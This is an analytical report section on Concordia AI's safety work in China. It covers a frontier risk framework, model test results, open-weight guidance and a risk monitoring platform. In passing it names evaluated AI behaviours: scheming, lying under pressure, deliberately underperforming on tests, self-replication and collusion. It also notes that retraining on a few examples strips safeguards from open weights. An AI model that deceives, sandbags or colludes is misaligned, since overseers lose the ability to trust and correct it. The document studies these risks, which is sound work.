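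The criticism applies most strongly to Tse's op-ed in Time (2025). To show that China takes safety seriously, Tse writes that regulators require safety assessments before a generative AI product is released and had removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. Tse adds that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years. Even if all of this is true, it is weak evidence that China takes frontier risk seriously, because much of this system exists to control political content. Singer and colleagues say the same of the required assessments, and Ng had made a similar point in a talk a year earlier. Tse's other evidence is more relevant, especially the doubling of research papers on frontier safety within a year.

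Concordia AI's longer reports are more careful, but they contain little about censorship as a harm in itself. The spring 2024 edition mentions a Chinese benchmark that tests models for "Chinese values, such as harmony" but does not discuss it further. A report about frontier risk can fairly leave censorship to others, but its foreign readers need to know that when a Chinese regulator calls a model safe, it partly means that the model will not discuss certain things.

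## Safety frameworks and model testing with and about Chinese companies

Since 2025 Concordia AI has focused more on the companies that build AI models. The clearest examples are the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab, and a platform where it publishes its own tests of models from China and abroad. The framework sets out procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If companies are adopting safer practices, which is the second step of the theory of change, some evidence should appear here.

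### How the framework works

The framework came out in July 2025 and covers four kinds of risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* website classifies them by source. Misuse comes from outsiders with bad intentions. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's bad judgement in critical infrastructure. Systemic risk arises when institutions cannot keep up with the spread of AI, even if no single model is the cause.

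What a developer should do depends on two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and the developer may release it with ordinary precautions. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and explicit authorisation. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should restrict or suspend its release, and perhaps its development.

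To place a model in a zone, assessors consider what it can do, who or what might use that ability to cause harm, and where the model will run. A model that can give detailed information about viruses is less dangerous inside one laboratory's closed system than in a public chatbot. A company can therefore reduce the risk by limiting access, without changing the model.

Version 2.0 followed in July 2026, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The main measures for a model in the yellow zone are user identity checks, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and supervision of how customers deploy it. The framework also recommends that developers set up risk committees and review boards. It has no legal force, so companies can choose whether to follow it.

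### The first tests

The Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, scheming (including lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly on tests), uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

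No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for scheming and self-replication, except some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone in Concordia AI's own area, and they wanted more detailed work before claiming more.

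That last result shows that the framework could do little by itself. A model in the yellow zone should have stronger safeguards before release, but these models had already been released, and most of the companies had never agreed to follow the framework.

A second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the areas in February 2026. It added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and also tested defences, including a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities automatically. Concordia AI appears in the acknowledgements only for the 2025 work, so Shanghai AI Lab probably did the new testing without it. The lab has also released a toolkit with more than 25 safety datasets, which other developers can use on their own models.

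### Adapting it to open weights

Many of the controls in the framework assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights instead, and then cannot see or control what people do with them. In November 2026 Concordia AI published a companion framework for this case with Z.AI, a Chinese developer with roots in Tsinghua University. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three zones but changes what follows from them.

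| Zone | Under the general framework | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, if even a version without safeguards would be acceptable |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and obtain authorisation | Release in stages, or only to vetted users, or keep the model on the company's servers for now |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already out, only outside measures remain |

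Developers have to judge an open model by the worst that a skilled team could make of it. Before release, they should attack their own model by retraining it to remove its safeguards, then measure how dangerous it has become. They should also give outside auditors full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because once one professional team has done the difficult work of altering an open model, it can post the result for everyone else.

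They acknowledge that the available safeguards are poor. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but researchers have broken leading methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing the dangerous material from the training data works better, since a user can't reactivate what the model never learned, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

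How much scrutiny a model needs also depends on how it compares with models already available. One that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continued monitoring, while one well behind them needs only simplified checks. This is sensible for a single release, but a series of releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. The framework acknowledges this problem and recommends periodic reviews.

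It is less convincing on where to set the thresholds. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the danger against society's ability to withstand it. A company under commercial pressure could use this standard to justify many releases. The same model may also be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences but not in one without them, and published weights are available in both.

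The companion framework also omits loss of control from its list of risks that open weights make worse, for lack of substantial evidence. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if the evidence changes. The omission may accurately reflect the research, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open model, which would matter a great deal if one escaped control.

The document contains Concordia AI's most recent description of its aims, newer than Tse's from 2025. The organization wants to "steer AI development" towards its benefits while identifying and reducing catastrophic risks and coordinating global preparation for them. This description does not mention field-building either.

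### The monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. According to the launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI calls it the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

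Each model gets a capability score, based on tests of what it can do, and a safety score, based on tests such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A risk index summarises the danger in each area. The launch post does not include the formula, but the cyberattack figures give an idea of how the index behaves.

| Cyberattack test | Best score a year earlier | Best score, third quarter of 2025 | Increase |
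|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of attack methods (WMDP-Cyber) | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities (CyberSecEval2) | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
| Hacking exercises (CyBench) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |

The simple average of the three best scores rose 47%, from 49.8 to 73.2. The highest cyberattack risk index for any model rose only 31%, probably because the index also accounts for safeguards. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable but had consistently low risk indices in every area, so a model can set a record for hacking ability without setting one for risk.

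The highest index also rose by 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures support a narrower claim than the post's headline that risks had "risen sharply". The highest index is a running maximum, so it can never fall, and one reckless developer can push it up. For example, the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok models rose sharply, while DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in the other three areas and then improved.

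More worryingly, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biology laboratory protocols. On one test of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. Reasoning models were much more capable than non-reasoning models but about as safe.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker. It relies partly on an honesty test, on which only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. A model that lies may be harder to supervise, but lying is weak evidence that it could escape supervision.

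In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is plausible, since a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and check fairly easily whether it does. Customers and regulators will also notice if it doesn't, while few customers ask whether a model would deceive its developer.

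Version 2.0 of the platform, which Concordia AI launched at WAIC on 19 July 2026, produced a much more alarming result. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase is surely real, because models had become much better at cyberattacks. But the old tests could hardly have shown such a large increase, since even perfect scores on all three cyberattack tests in the table would have raised their average by only another 37%. Unless safeguards had collapsed, which would be odd so soon after the first-quarter report, much of the increase probably comes from harder tests or a new way of calculating the index. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 31%.

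### Whether any company changed course

The platform measures risk but does not directly reduce it. It could still help if a bad score led a developer to fix a weakness, or led a regulator or large customer to demand the fix. No documented case of either has come to light. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety 2026* lists both projects on the programme of a 2026 event in Singapore, so specialists abroad know about them, but that is not evidence of adoption.

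Z.AI is the company most likely to have changed its behaviour. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and held back the weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

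Concordia AI may have contributed to the delay. It had held workshops on the risks of open weights in Paris and Shanghai earlier that year, and three Z.AI staff later helped write the November framework. But neither organisation has said that Concordia AI's work led to the delay, and the framework cites the release only as an example of good practice. The framework may simply describe what Z.AI was already doing.

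There are other explanations too. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had already noted in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that Z.AI was disclosing more about how it assessed risks. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported a month before the release that analysts thought new Chinese rules on open models might be imminent, so Z.AI had good reason to look careful.

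Even so, Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, has put its name to detailed advice that could delay its own products. Other Chinese companies may take this advice more seriously than if it came from a research group. However, Z.AI does not promise in the document to follow it.

Adoption of safety frameworks elsewhere in China appears limited. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that had published such policies, and none is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which may have hurt their grades. Even published policies are bound to have shortcomings,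 according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), because standards for managing AI risk are so new.

Concordia AI's influence on official standards is just as hard to establish. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, less than two months after the Shanghai framework. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) describes the drafters only as professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Concordia AI sits on national standards committees and could have contributed, but no published source attributes any clause to it. Influence can be documented only in the other direction, since Concordia AI and Z.AI cite TC260 to support their own recommendations.

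### Rating possible clients

Concordia AI earns consulting fees from companies it has not named, and it now publishes risk ratings of the companies most likely to want its advice. A developer might hire it hoping for a better rating. In the launch post, Concordia AI did not say whether any of the 15 developers had paid it, or how it would handle a client's results.

Some features of the platform limit the danger. Most of the tests come from other researchers, so a developer or a rival evaluator can repeat them and dispute a score. Concordia AI also names companies when their results are bad. It reported a steep rise in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan models, and it gave its best overall marks to two American developers. But it still chooses the tests and how to combine them, and a change of method, like the one that probably came with version 2.0, can change companies' rankings even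 if the test results stay the same.

Z.AI staff helped to write the November framework, which presents Z.AI's own release as an example to others. The framework names outside reviewers but has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Three months earlier, Concordia AI's researcher had praised the same release in the press as a sign that Chinese practice was "becoming more sophisticated". The two organisations may already have been working together by then, which readers of that comment would have wanted to know.
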